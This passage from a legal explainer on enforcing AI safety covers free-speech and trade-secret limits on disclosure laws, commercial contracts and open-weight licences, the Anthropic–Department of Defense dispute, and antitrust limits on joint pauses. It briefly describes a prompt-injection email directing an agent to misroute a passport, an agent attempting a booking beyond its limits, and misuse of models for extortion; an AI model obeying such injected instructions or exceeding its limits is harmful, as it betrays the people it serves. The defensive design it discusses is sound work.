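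Two Ninth Circuit decisions give that argument some support. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court held that California probably couldn't make online companies write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In both cases, the judges objected that the state was making companies express opinions on controversial speech.

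SB 53 is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge. It concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not which lawful opinions a company should publish, and developers choose their own thresholds and wording. Most of what they must report concerns their own tests and safeguards. The duty to follow a framework regulates conduct, so a challenge to that duty alone would be weak. But the duty depends on the developer having written a framework. If a court struck down the requirement to write and publish one, the state would have little to enforce.

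Trade secrets raise a different constitutional problem because they can be private property, and the government must pay compensation if it takes private property. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies reveal their ingredient lists to the public. xAI made a similar argument in December 2025 when it sued California over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block that law while the case continued.

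SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which gives them less to object to. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. But redactions make enforcement harder. If a developer redacts the threshold at which it considers a model too dangerous to release, the public can't tell whether a model has reached it. The attorney general can demand the original, but needs some reason to ask for it. Illinois's auditors will see the unredacted text routinely.

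## Can contracts and licences make deployers and users keep to safety terms?

California's SB 53 regulates how developers manage their own models. It doesn't stop a clinic from letting a chatbot diagnose patients unsupervised, or a criminal from using one to write ransomware. Developers try to prevent such uses through the contracts that customers accept when they buy access. These contracts are much easier to enforce than a published promise, but developers usually write them, largely to protect themselves.

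### How safety terms reach the user

Suppose a hospital buys access to Claude to run a chatbot for patients. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make its acceptable-use policy part of the contract with the hospital and apply the policy to the hospital's patients too. The patients may never have seen the policy, so in practice Anthropic relies on the hospital to hold them to it. The hospital is responsible for all activity under its account, and if someone sues Anthropic because a patient broke the policy, the hospital must defend the claim and pay any judgment. It therefore has good reason to include the same restrictions in its own terms for patients.

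The developer's terms still apply when a customer buys through another company. Anthropic (2024) made a direct agreement with customers who used Claude on Google's Vertex cloud platform, and a separate version of Anthropic's terms covers US government buyers that order through the reseller Carahsoft.

The policies differ in how they restrict medical advice. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review medical advice before it reaches a consumer and the deployer to disclose that it used AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Google's 2025 terms for developers who build on its Gemini models banned using them to give medical advice at all. A hospital chatbot that answers patients' questions about their own symptoms with no clinician involved would probably break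 all three.

Deployers may also need to act on warnings that their contracts don't mention. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* points out that a company might face a claim that it should have known about a risk described in the developer's safety report. Courts may expect the company to account for that risk in its product design, its own contracts and its limits on use.

### Whom the terms protect

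Anthropic's commercial terms contain some provisions that help the public and many that don't:

| Term | What it does | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use policy | Bans harmful uses and requires safeguards for some risky ones | The public |
| Notice to users | Makes the deployer warn users to check factual claims | Users, and Anthropic if they sue |
| Information requests | Makes the deployer help Anthropic verify its identity and use | The public, if Anthropic asks |
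| Suspension | Lets Anthropic cut off access if it reasonably believes a customer is breaking the rules | The public and Anthropic |
| Ban on competing models | Stops customers from using Claude to train a rival | Anthropic |
| "As is" disclaimer | Excludes any promise that Claude's answers are accurate | Anthropic |
| Cap on damages | Limits each side's liability to 12 months' fees | Mostly Anthropic |

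The indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses or legal costs) are lopsided. Anthropic covers customers against claims that their authorised use of Claude infringed someone's intellectual property. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that IBM and Google have made similar offers, generally not for free products. Anthropic doesn't cover claims that Claude injured someone, but the customer must cover claims against Anthropic that arise from breaches of the acceptable-use policy. The cap on damages doesn't apply to indemnities.

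Suppose the hospital pays Anthropic $200,000 a year, follows every rule, and loses a $5 million lawsuit over bad advice from the chatbot. It could recover at most $200,000 from Anthropic, and only by proving that Anthropic broke the contract, which is hard when Anthropic promises so little about quality. If the hospital had skipped the required professional review and the patient had won the $5 million from Anthropic instead, the hospital might have to indemnify Anthropic for the full amount. The indemnity wouldn't cover any part of the claim caused by Anthropic's own misconduct or breach of contract. California law prevents a company from capping its liability for wilful injury, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025). None of these terms limits what the patient can claim, because the patient never agreed to them.

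Anthropic's agreement with customers incorporates its acceptable-use policy and price list but not its Responsible Scaling Policy. A customer may still have an indirect way to enforce Anthropic's safety commitments. In the agreement, Anthropic promises to obey the laws that apply to providing its services. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its published framework, so a customer could argue that breaking the framework also breaks the contract. No court has considered this argument. Even if it succeeded, the contract's liability cap and exclusion of lost profits would leave little money to recover.

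OpenAI's slightly more generous business terms of November 2023 included a promise that the service would match its documentation in all important respects. This could help a customer if the documentation described a safety feature that didn't work.

### Why developers suspend accounts and rarely sue

A developer that finds a customer breaking its acceptable-use policy can suspend access, end the contract, claim damages or ask a court for an injunction. Suspension is usually the most effective because it stops the misuse at once and doesn't require a judge. Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes the customer broke the rules, and it isn't liable to the customer for losses the suspension causes. Ending the contract normally takes 30 days' notice.

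Damages are a poor substitute because the harm from misuse mostly falls on strangers, so the developer may have lost nothing itself. Anthropic's liability cap also limits what its customers owe Anthropic. If a fraudster paid $3,000 over the past year for access and used it to steal $2 million, Anthropic could recover at most $3,000 for its own losses, although the indemnity would cover Anthropic if the victims sued. Under the terms, most disputes go to private arbitration, but either side can seek an injunction, which could stop someone from opening new accounts if the developer knew who they were.

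Suspension also has weaknesses. The developer has to notice the misuse first, and often does so late. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had banned a criminal who had used Claude in a data-extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. A banned user can move to another company's model. A developer may hesitate to suspend a customer that pays it hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and nobody else can make it do so. A mistaken suspension can also be dangerous, for instance if the hospital's chatbot stops working overnight when no one is on duty to answer patients.

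Companies sometimes sue people who get around their safeguards. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had allegedly used stolen customer credentials to generate harmful images with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft relied mainly on laws against hacking and similar wrongs, and a court let it seize a website the group used. That approach works against people who break in, but not against a paying customer who ignores the rules.

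### When the weights are public

A developer can suspend access only while it controls the computers that run the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model privately, and the developer can't switch those copies off.

Meta can end the Llama licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model. People who pass the model on must include a copy of the licence. But in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work, which Meta's policy prohibited. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to take the model back. Some developers don't try to restrict use. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without an acceptable-use policy.

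Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Peter Henderson, who teaches computer science and public policy at Princeton, doubt that restrictions on the use of AI models are enforceable. They argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a licence permits something the owner could otherwise forbid, and that developers may have no right to forbid copying of a model's weights. Copyright protects human expression, and although engineers choose the training data and method, an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The expense of training doesn't make the weights copyrightable, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that hard work alone doesn't earn copyright. Trade-secret law can't protect weights that the developer has published.

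If Lemley and Henderson are right, someone who gets a copy of Llama from a friend needs no permission from Meta to use it. Meta could still sue for breach of contract if that person had accepted its licence. But federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that resemble copyright claims, and courts might decide that it also overrides a contract controlling the use of uncopyrightable material. Lemley and Henderson found no developer that had gone to court for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to prohibit, since private restrictions can also block legitimate research and competition.

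A developer could first reply that copyright should protect model weights because it protects the machine code of ordinary software, even though a program generates that code from human-written source code. The analogy is weak because machine code is a translation of what a programmer wrote, and no engineer wrote a version of the weights.

Contract claims can also succeed without copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a telephone directory on CD-ROM, even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings. Other courts have been less willing to enforce such terms. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a contract claim against Google for copying song lyrics from the website Genius, because the claim was too close to a copyright claim. A ban on designing weapons is further from copyright than a ban on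 copying lyrics, so a claim based on it has a better chance of succeeding. Lemley and Henderson likewise think that restrictions on harmful use would fare better than restrictions on competition.

Courts have enforced free licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a developer sued a company that had used his free model-railway software without giving the credit his licence required. The appeals court held that the requirement was a condition of permission to copy, so breaking it could infringe copyright and justify an injunction. But the case depended on valid copyright in the code. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence condition infringes copyright only if the condition relates to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. So even if Meta owned copyright in its weights, a user who broke its ban on weapons work might be liable only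 for breach of contract, unless Meta ended the licence and the user kept making copies.

These licences are therefore most useful against established companies that download a model from its developer, accept the terms and want to avoid a lawsuit. They are almost useless against an anonymous user who got a copy from a file-sharing site. Meta would find it hard to prove damages even against an established company, because it charges nothing for Llama and the victims of misuse are third parties.

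### What a large buyer can demand

Customers with enough bargaining power can also use contracts to impose safety terms on developers. A small business has to accept the developer's standard terms, while a government that buys for many agencies can write its own.

In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to write contracts that let them monitor an AI system's performance and that bar vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without consent. A July 2025 executive order calls for a more controversial term requiring language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor hasn't fixed a violation of that term, the vendor must pay to remove the model.

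EU buyers can use model contract clauses that a group of procurement experts updated in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The fuller version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system, keep automatic logs, allow human oversight and submit to audits. The clauses are voluntary, and buyers must add their own terms on liability and payment. A city that adopted the clauses without adding those terms would have strong rights to information but would rely on general contract law for a remedy.

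The False Claims Act also helps enforce federal contracts by punishing companies that knowingly seek government money under false pretences. A developer that billed an agency while hiding its failure to run a required safety test could owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, which gives insiders a strong incentive to report. In May 2025 the defence company Raytheon and a firm that had bought one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements in its contracts. The Act could apply to AI safety tests in the same way if the contract makes them an important condition of payment.

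A buyer can also use its bargaining power to remove safety terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, proposed a clause that would let agencies use a contractor's AI for any lawful government purpose. The Department of Defense had already demanded such a term from Anthropic.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using special versions of Claude through Anthropic's partners in March 2025. Anthropic allowed the Department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which its ordinary policy restricted, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a separate two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts come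 mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

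Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March. The next day, the official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract.

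#### What the contract could and couldn't do

The dispute shows how little a developer can do to enforce use restrictions against a customer that runs the model on its own systems. The court found that the limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts or shut down a model after delivery, so it couldn't detect a violation or suspend access in response. It would have had to complain to the partners that had accepted its policy. Companies that contract with the US government can generally win only money for a breach, not a court order requiring the government to keep to the contract.

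The Department nevertheless seems to have treated the existing terms as binding. In its memorandum, it complained that Anthropic had questioned a military operation that was "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service", but it didn't claim a right to ignore those terms. So the restrictions may well have worked while they were in force, although nobody outside the Department can confirm this.

Both courts that have heard the dispute accept that the Department can buy its AI elsewhere, but they disagree about whether it could also label Anthropic a security risk. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Hegseth relied on two statutes, one specific to the Department and one covering federal procurement generally, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

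On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do either. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. But her order doesn't stop agencies from lawfully ending their contracts with Anthropic.

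On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Department on the second statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The statute covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority thought that Anthropic's training of each new version of Claude could qualify. The majority rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that the statute covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

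The majority's reasoning creates a serious problem for safety terms. A developer enforces its restrictions best when it can train a model to refuse prohibited requests or cut off a customer that makes them, but under this ruling those abilities can help the government justify excluding the developer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Department on similar grounds, arguing that the Department can't depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses. That concern would be compelling if Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence before Judge Lin showed that it couldn't. The remaining concern is that a future version might behave differently, but the Department already tests each version before approving it.

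The exclusion may also cost Anthropic business with companies that supply the Department. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers are advising contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the Department could instead have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. A developer that refuses to drop a safety term normally risks losing one customer, but here the Department could also pressure other customers to leave.

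On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Even if Anthropic won completely, the Department wouldn't have to accept its restrictions.

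### Drafting a clause that works

A hospital with enough bargaining power could get much better protection than the standard terms offer. For its patient chatbot, it might propose the following:

> 1. **Standard.** The Developer shall not supply a version of the Model unless the Laboratory has put 3,000 questions from the Question Bank to that version and found no Dangerous Answer. Schedule 1 defines "Question Bank" and "Dangerous Answer". The Developer may submit each version no more than twice.
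>
> 2. **Evidence.** The Laboratory shall select the questions and keep them secret. It shall send both parties a digitally signed record of every attempt, stating the version's fingerprint, the date and the result.
>
> 3. **Trigger.** A Safety Failure exists whenever the version answering patients has no signed record of a pass. The Hospital need not prove harm.
>
> 4. **Remedy.** During a Safety Failure, the Hospital's system shall send patients' questions to the last version that passed or, if there is none, to staff. The escrow agent shall pay the Hospital $10,000 a day from the Developer's $1 million deposit. The Hospital may also end the contract or seek an injunction. The general cap on damages does not apply to this clause.
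>
> 5. **Changes.** Only a document signed by both parties can change this clause.

A judge has to be able to apply the standard without deciding what "safe" means. The test also needs enough questions to catch rare failures. If passing means giving no dangerous answers to 3,000 questions, a version that gives one per 1,000 questions has only about a 5% chance of passing. However, a better version that gives one per 10,000 still has about a 26% chance of failing. Allowing a second attempt reduces that to about 7%, but it raises the worse version's chance of passing to about 10%. Unlimited attempts would make the test worthless. These figures assume that the test questions resemble what patients ask, which is why Schedule 1 would probably take longer to negotiate than the clause itself.

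The evidence paragraph prevents the developer from assessing its own model. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. The digital signature shows that the laboratory issued the record. Recording every attempt prevents the developer from hiding failures, or from retrying with a trivially changed model without the hospital noticing.

Most contract disputes are about whether a breach occurred and how much it cost. The trigger avoids disputes about whether a breach occurred, because a computer can compare the running model's fingerprint with the laboratory's signed records. If the developer hosts the model, the hospital also needs assurance that the reported fingerprint is genuine. Some chips can provide this by signing a report of the software they are running.

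The fixed daily payment avoids the second question. California courts generally enforce such a payment between businesses unless it was unreasonable when they signed the contract, so the hospital should base it on a realistic cost, such as hiring nurses to answer patients' questions. With the deposit, the hospital doesn't have to sue to get paid. Redirecting patients' questions is more important than the money because it protects patients immediately and doesn't leave them without help.

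Paragraph 5 overrides the developer's usual right to change its terms. Anthropic, for example, can normally update its commercial terms on 30 days' notice. The clause doesn't give patients a right to sue.

### Checking an action before it happens

The clause provides for a check before the hospital uses a model, but an AI agent that can spend money or send records may need a check on every action. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that the parties write their agreement in a formal language and that the agent supply a mathematical proof that each action complies with it. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. The agent has no other way to reach whatever the contract protects.

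In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the right consulate. Both sides chose in advance the AI model that rates the hotels. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission but can't prove that the hotel meets the minimum rating, so the Airlock rejects the booking. The Airlock also blocks the agent when a malicious email tells it to send the passport elsewhere. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee until the agent proves that it has booked every night and obtained the visa. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

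Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the limits hold whatever the agent does, even if it is malicious, and checked their work in the proof language Lean. The guarantee depends on the Airlock working properly, on accurate descriptions of what the agent's tools do, and on a contract that captures what the parties wanted. For example, if the hotel-rating model gives a terrible hotel 8 out of 10, the agent can still book it. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract.

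The hospital couldn't use this method to guarantee good medical advice, because nobody can write a complete formal definition of it. The hospital could use the method for narrower rules, such as requiring a pharmacist to approve each dosage instruction before it reaches a patient. The Airlock could confirm that the pharmacist approved the instruction, but not that the pharmacist read it carefully.

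## Can rival developers bind one another to a safety standard?

A hospital's contract can stop a developer from supplying an untested chatbot, but rivals outside the contract could still skip the tests and sell their own chatbots sooner. A developer worried about this might want a contract with its rivals, and might accept an expensive safeguard, or even a pause in training, if they had to do the same.

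### Why a developer might want to be bound

Take two developers, A and B, that are each deciding whether to hold back a new model for three months of safety testing. If only one of them tests, the other takes its customers. If both release early, neither gains customers, and both run a greater risk of an accident that puts buyers off AI. The table gives A's profit and then B's, in millions of dollars:

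| | B tests | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| A releases early | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

Developer A earns $20 million more by releasing early, whatever developer B does, and B is in the same position. So both release early and earn $40 million each, although they would have earned $60 million each if both had tested. Unenforceable promises don't help, because each developer still gains $20 million by breaking its promise.

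Now they sign a contract under which a company that releases early forfeits $30 million to an independent fund:

| | B tests | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 60, 60 | 20, 50 |
| A releases early | 50, 20 | 10, 10 |

Each company now does better by testing, whatever the other does. Any penalty above $20 million would be enough if auditors caught every breach, but it would have to exceed $40 million if they caught only half.

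Real developers have described their position in similar terms. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter asking developers to pause for six months, but no developer did. In 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pact also has to include everyone who could overtake its members. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

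The tables leave out the customers, who would have had the new models three months earlier. Competition law exists largely to protect them.

### What US law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A few kinds of agreement between competitors are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against benefits to competition, such as a better product.

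A joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits outright. It made an exception for the college sports association because teams can't run a league without agreeing on some things, but it still struck down the association's limits on televised football. Developers would struggle to use this exception because they already sell models without such an agreement.

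Customers who win a Section 1 case can recover three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes. Courts also won't enforce a promise if keeping it would violate the Act. If the testing pact were illegal, nobody could make B pay the $30 million, and the companies would be back in the situation shown in the first table, with an added risk of lawsuits.

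### Three safety disputes at the Supreme Court

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an engineers' association that barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, and called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public.

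Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But the engineers could have made the same argument about people who drive across bridges. Developers would do better to argue that their standard improves competition, for instance by letting buyers compare models on the same test.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market, and Hydrolevel sold a competing version with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped to draft an inquiry to the society, and the subcommittee's chairman answered it with a letter implying that a time delay could be dangerous. McDonnell &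 Miller then used the letter to put customers off Hydrolevel's device. The Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, because the two men had appeared to act on its behalf. An AI testing body would run the same risk if it let one developer's staff decide whether a rival's model had passed. (Negligence claims against standards bodies raise separate questions.)

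The third case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), concerned a vote by the National Fire Protection Association on whether its electrical code, which many governments adopt as law, should approve plastic conduit for wiring. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers hadn't broken the association's rules. Antitrust law allows companies to lobby governments, and they argued that they had in effect been lobbying the governments that adopt the code. The Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result.

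### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit "technical development". Prohibited agreements are void, and the European Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An agreement is exempt if the companies show that it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it needs to and leaves enough competition.

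This gives developers a defence that is unavailable in the US for agreements that are banned outright, though a joint pause would still be hard to justify. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice considered a plan by Ireland's main beef processors to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter, in response to what they said was a crisis of overcapacity. The court held that the plan's object was to restrict competition, but the processors could still argue that its benefits justified an exception.

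The Commission's 2023 guidelines are friendlier to technical standards. A standard normally doesn't restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

- any competitor in the affected market can take part in writing it
- the procedure is transparent
- nobody has to comply with it
- everyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

A standard that developers must follow would not meet the third condition. That doesn't make it automatically illegal, but the Commission would have to examine its effects. The guidelines' sustainability chapter does let participants bind themselves, subject to other conditions, and it covers social as well as environmental goals. Developers could argue that AI safety qualifies, but the guidelines don't mention it.

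### From shared incident data to a joint pause

The legal risk rises as an agreement takes more decisions away from each company:

| Agreement | Main concern | Risk under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | Companies might also reveal prices or product plans | Low |
| Common tests | The tests might favour some companies' methods or exclude a rival | Fairly low |
| Common release condition | Companies agree to keep some models off the market | Substantial |
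| Joint pause | Companies agree to stop developing or releasing models | High; possibly illegal outright |

Companies have found even the first kind uncomfortable. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. They wanted to detect attempts to collect their models' answers and use them to copy the models, but weren't sure how much they could lawfully share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law, and that exemption might cover some AI incidents. Congress let the Act lapse briefly in 2025 and then renewed it for short periods, so companies can't safely rely on it for a long-term scheme.

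OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain this restriction. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would also show each company what its rival was about to sell.

A shared release condition would be easiest to defend if it resembled an ordinary product-safety standard. An outside body would run a published test that any developer could take, and each company would still choose its own prices and release dates. The testing pact between A and B is riskier because it imposes a three-month delay even on a model that is already safe.

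Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett offer the most detailed proposal for a joint pause. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until the problem is solved. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement. A formal pact could be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. Separate contracts also didn't protect Apple when it signed similar deals with five publishers that raised e-book prices. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a conspiracy among the publishers.

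The terms that would make a pause credible also make it easier to challenge in court. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defecting all help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

### Safety measure or cartel?

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), by a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. That seems right for incident reports and tests, which need not limit what anyone sells. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities. Most thought existing law could handle such agreements without an exemption, but several wanted the agencies to issue guidance.

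The sceptics suspect the companies' motives. One of the Chamber's experts warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an exemption and new regulations, because the regulations could keep out new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

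This suspicion is hard to dispel because the pact, like a cartel, raises profits. In the payoff example, each company's profit rises from $40 million to $60 million. An enforcer would need other evidence that the delay made the models safer, such as faults the companies found and fixed during those three months.

#### The slowdown lawsuit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities and acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Within hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed the idea. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day the company's policy chief said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind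 for several weeks.

Four consumers sued the four companies on 18 September. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The consumers allege that a slowdown would reduce the value of their paid subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want triple damages and an injunction.

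The consumers must first show that the companies agreed to do something. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Musk wrote only that "Dario is right", which is an opinion. Hassabis said the details still needed working through, which suggests that nobody had settled them. OpenAI's weeks of joint work are better evidence, but the consumers must connect that work to slower development, and it may have concerned only testing or security.

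The complaint also treats Amodei's call for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. A careful company might ask for a waiver even if it thought its plan was lawful. Companies would have a reason to stop asking if courts held such requests against them.

### Ways to lower the risk

Developers could work through an open standards body. In *Allied Tube* the Court indicated that private standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps companies with a financial interest from biasing the result. A 2004 federal law also gives some protection to standards bodies that notify the government. Courts must judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. But the law doesn't protect the companies that sit on the committees, and most standards bodies don't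 make anyone comply.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers similar protection to companies that do research together, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow restrictions tied to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, if they are temporary, transparent and open to review. The amendment would cover a short pause after a failed test but not a general agreement to slow down.

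Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to challenge the plan. In April 2020 the Department cleared a plan by medical distributors to work with the government on supplying protective equipment. A letter doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because companies that carry out a government-approved voluntary agreement get a defence even against private antitrust suits. The government used this power for medical supplies during the pandemic. To use it for AI, the government would have to find that the agreement served national defence, and officials would then supervise the companies' work.

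The safest route is a law that orders every developer to stop at the same threshold, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Developers may lobby together for such a law without breaching the Sherman Act. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors.

#### What companies and agencies have done

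The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new guidance, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the agencies to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. In mid-November several of the Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance.

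AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Congress hasn't granted an exemption, and no business review letter on AI safety cooperation is publicly known.

The audits and board oversight in September's voluntary White House accord carry little antitrust risk, but the president's support wouldn't protect a riskier agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that tacit official approval would not have given them immunity.

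Anthropic has started to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees. It needed no antitrust exemption because it made the commitment alone, but OpenAI and Google have no duty to Anthropic to do the same.

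## How do private standards shape what counts as negligence?

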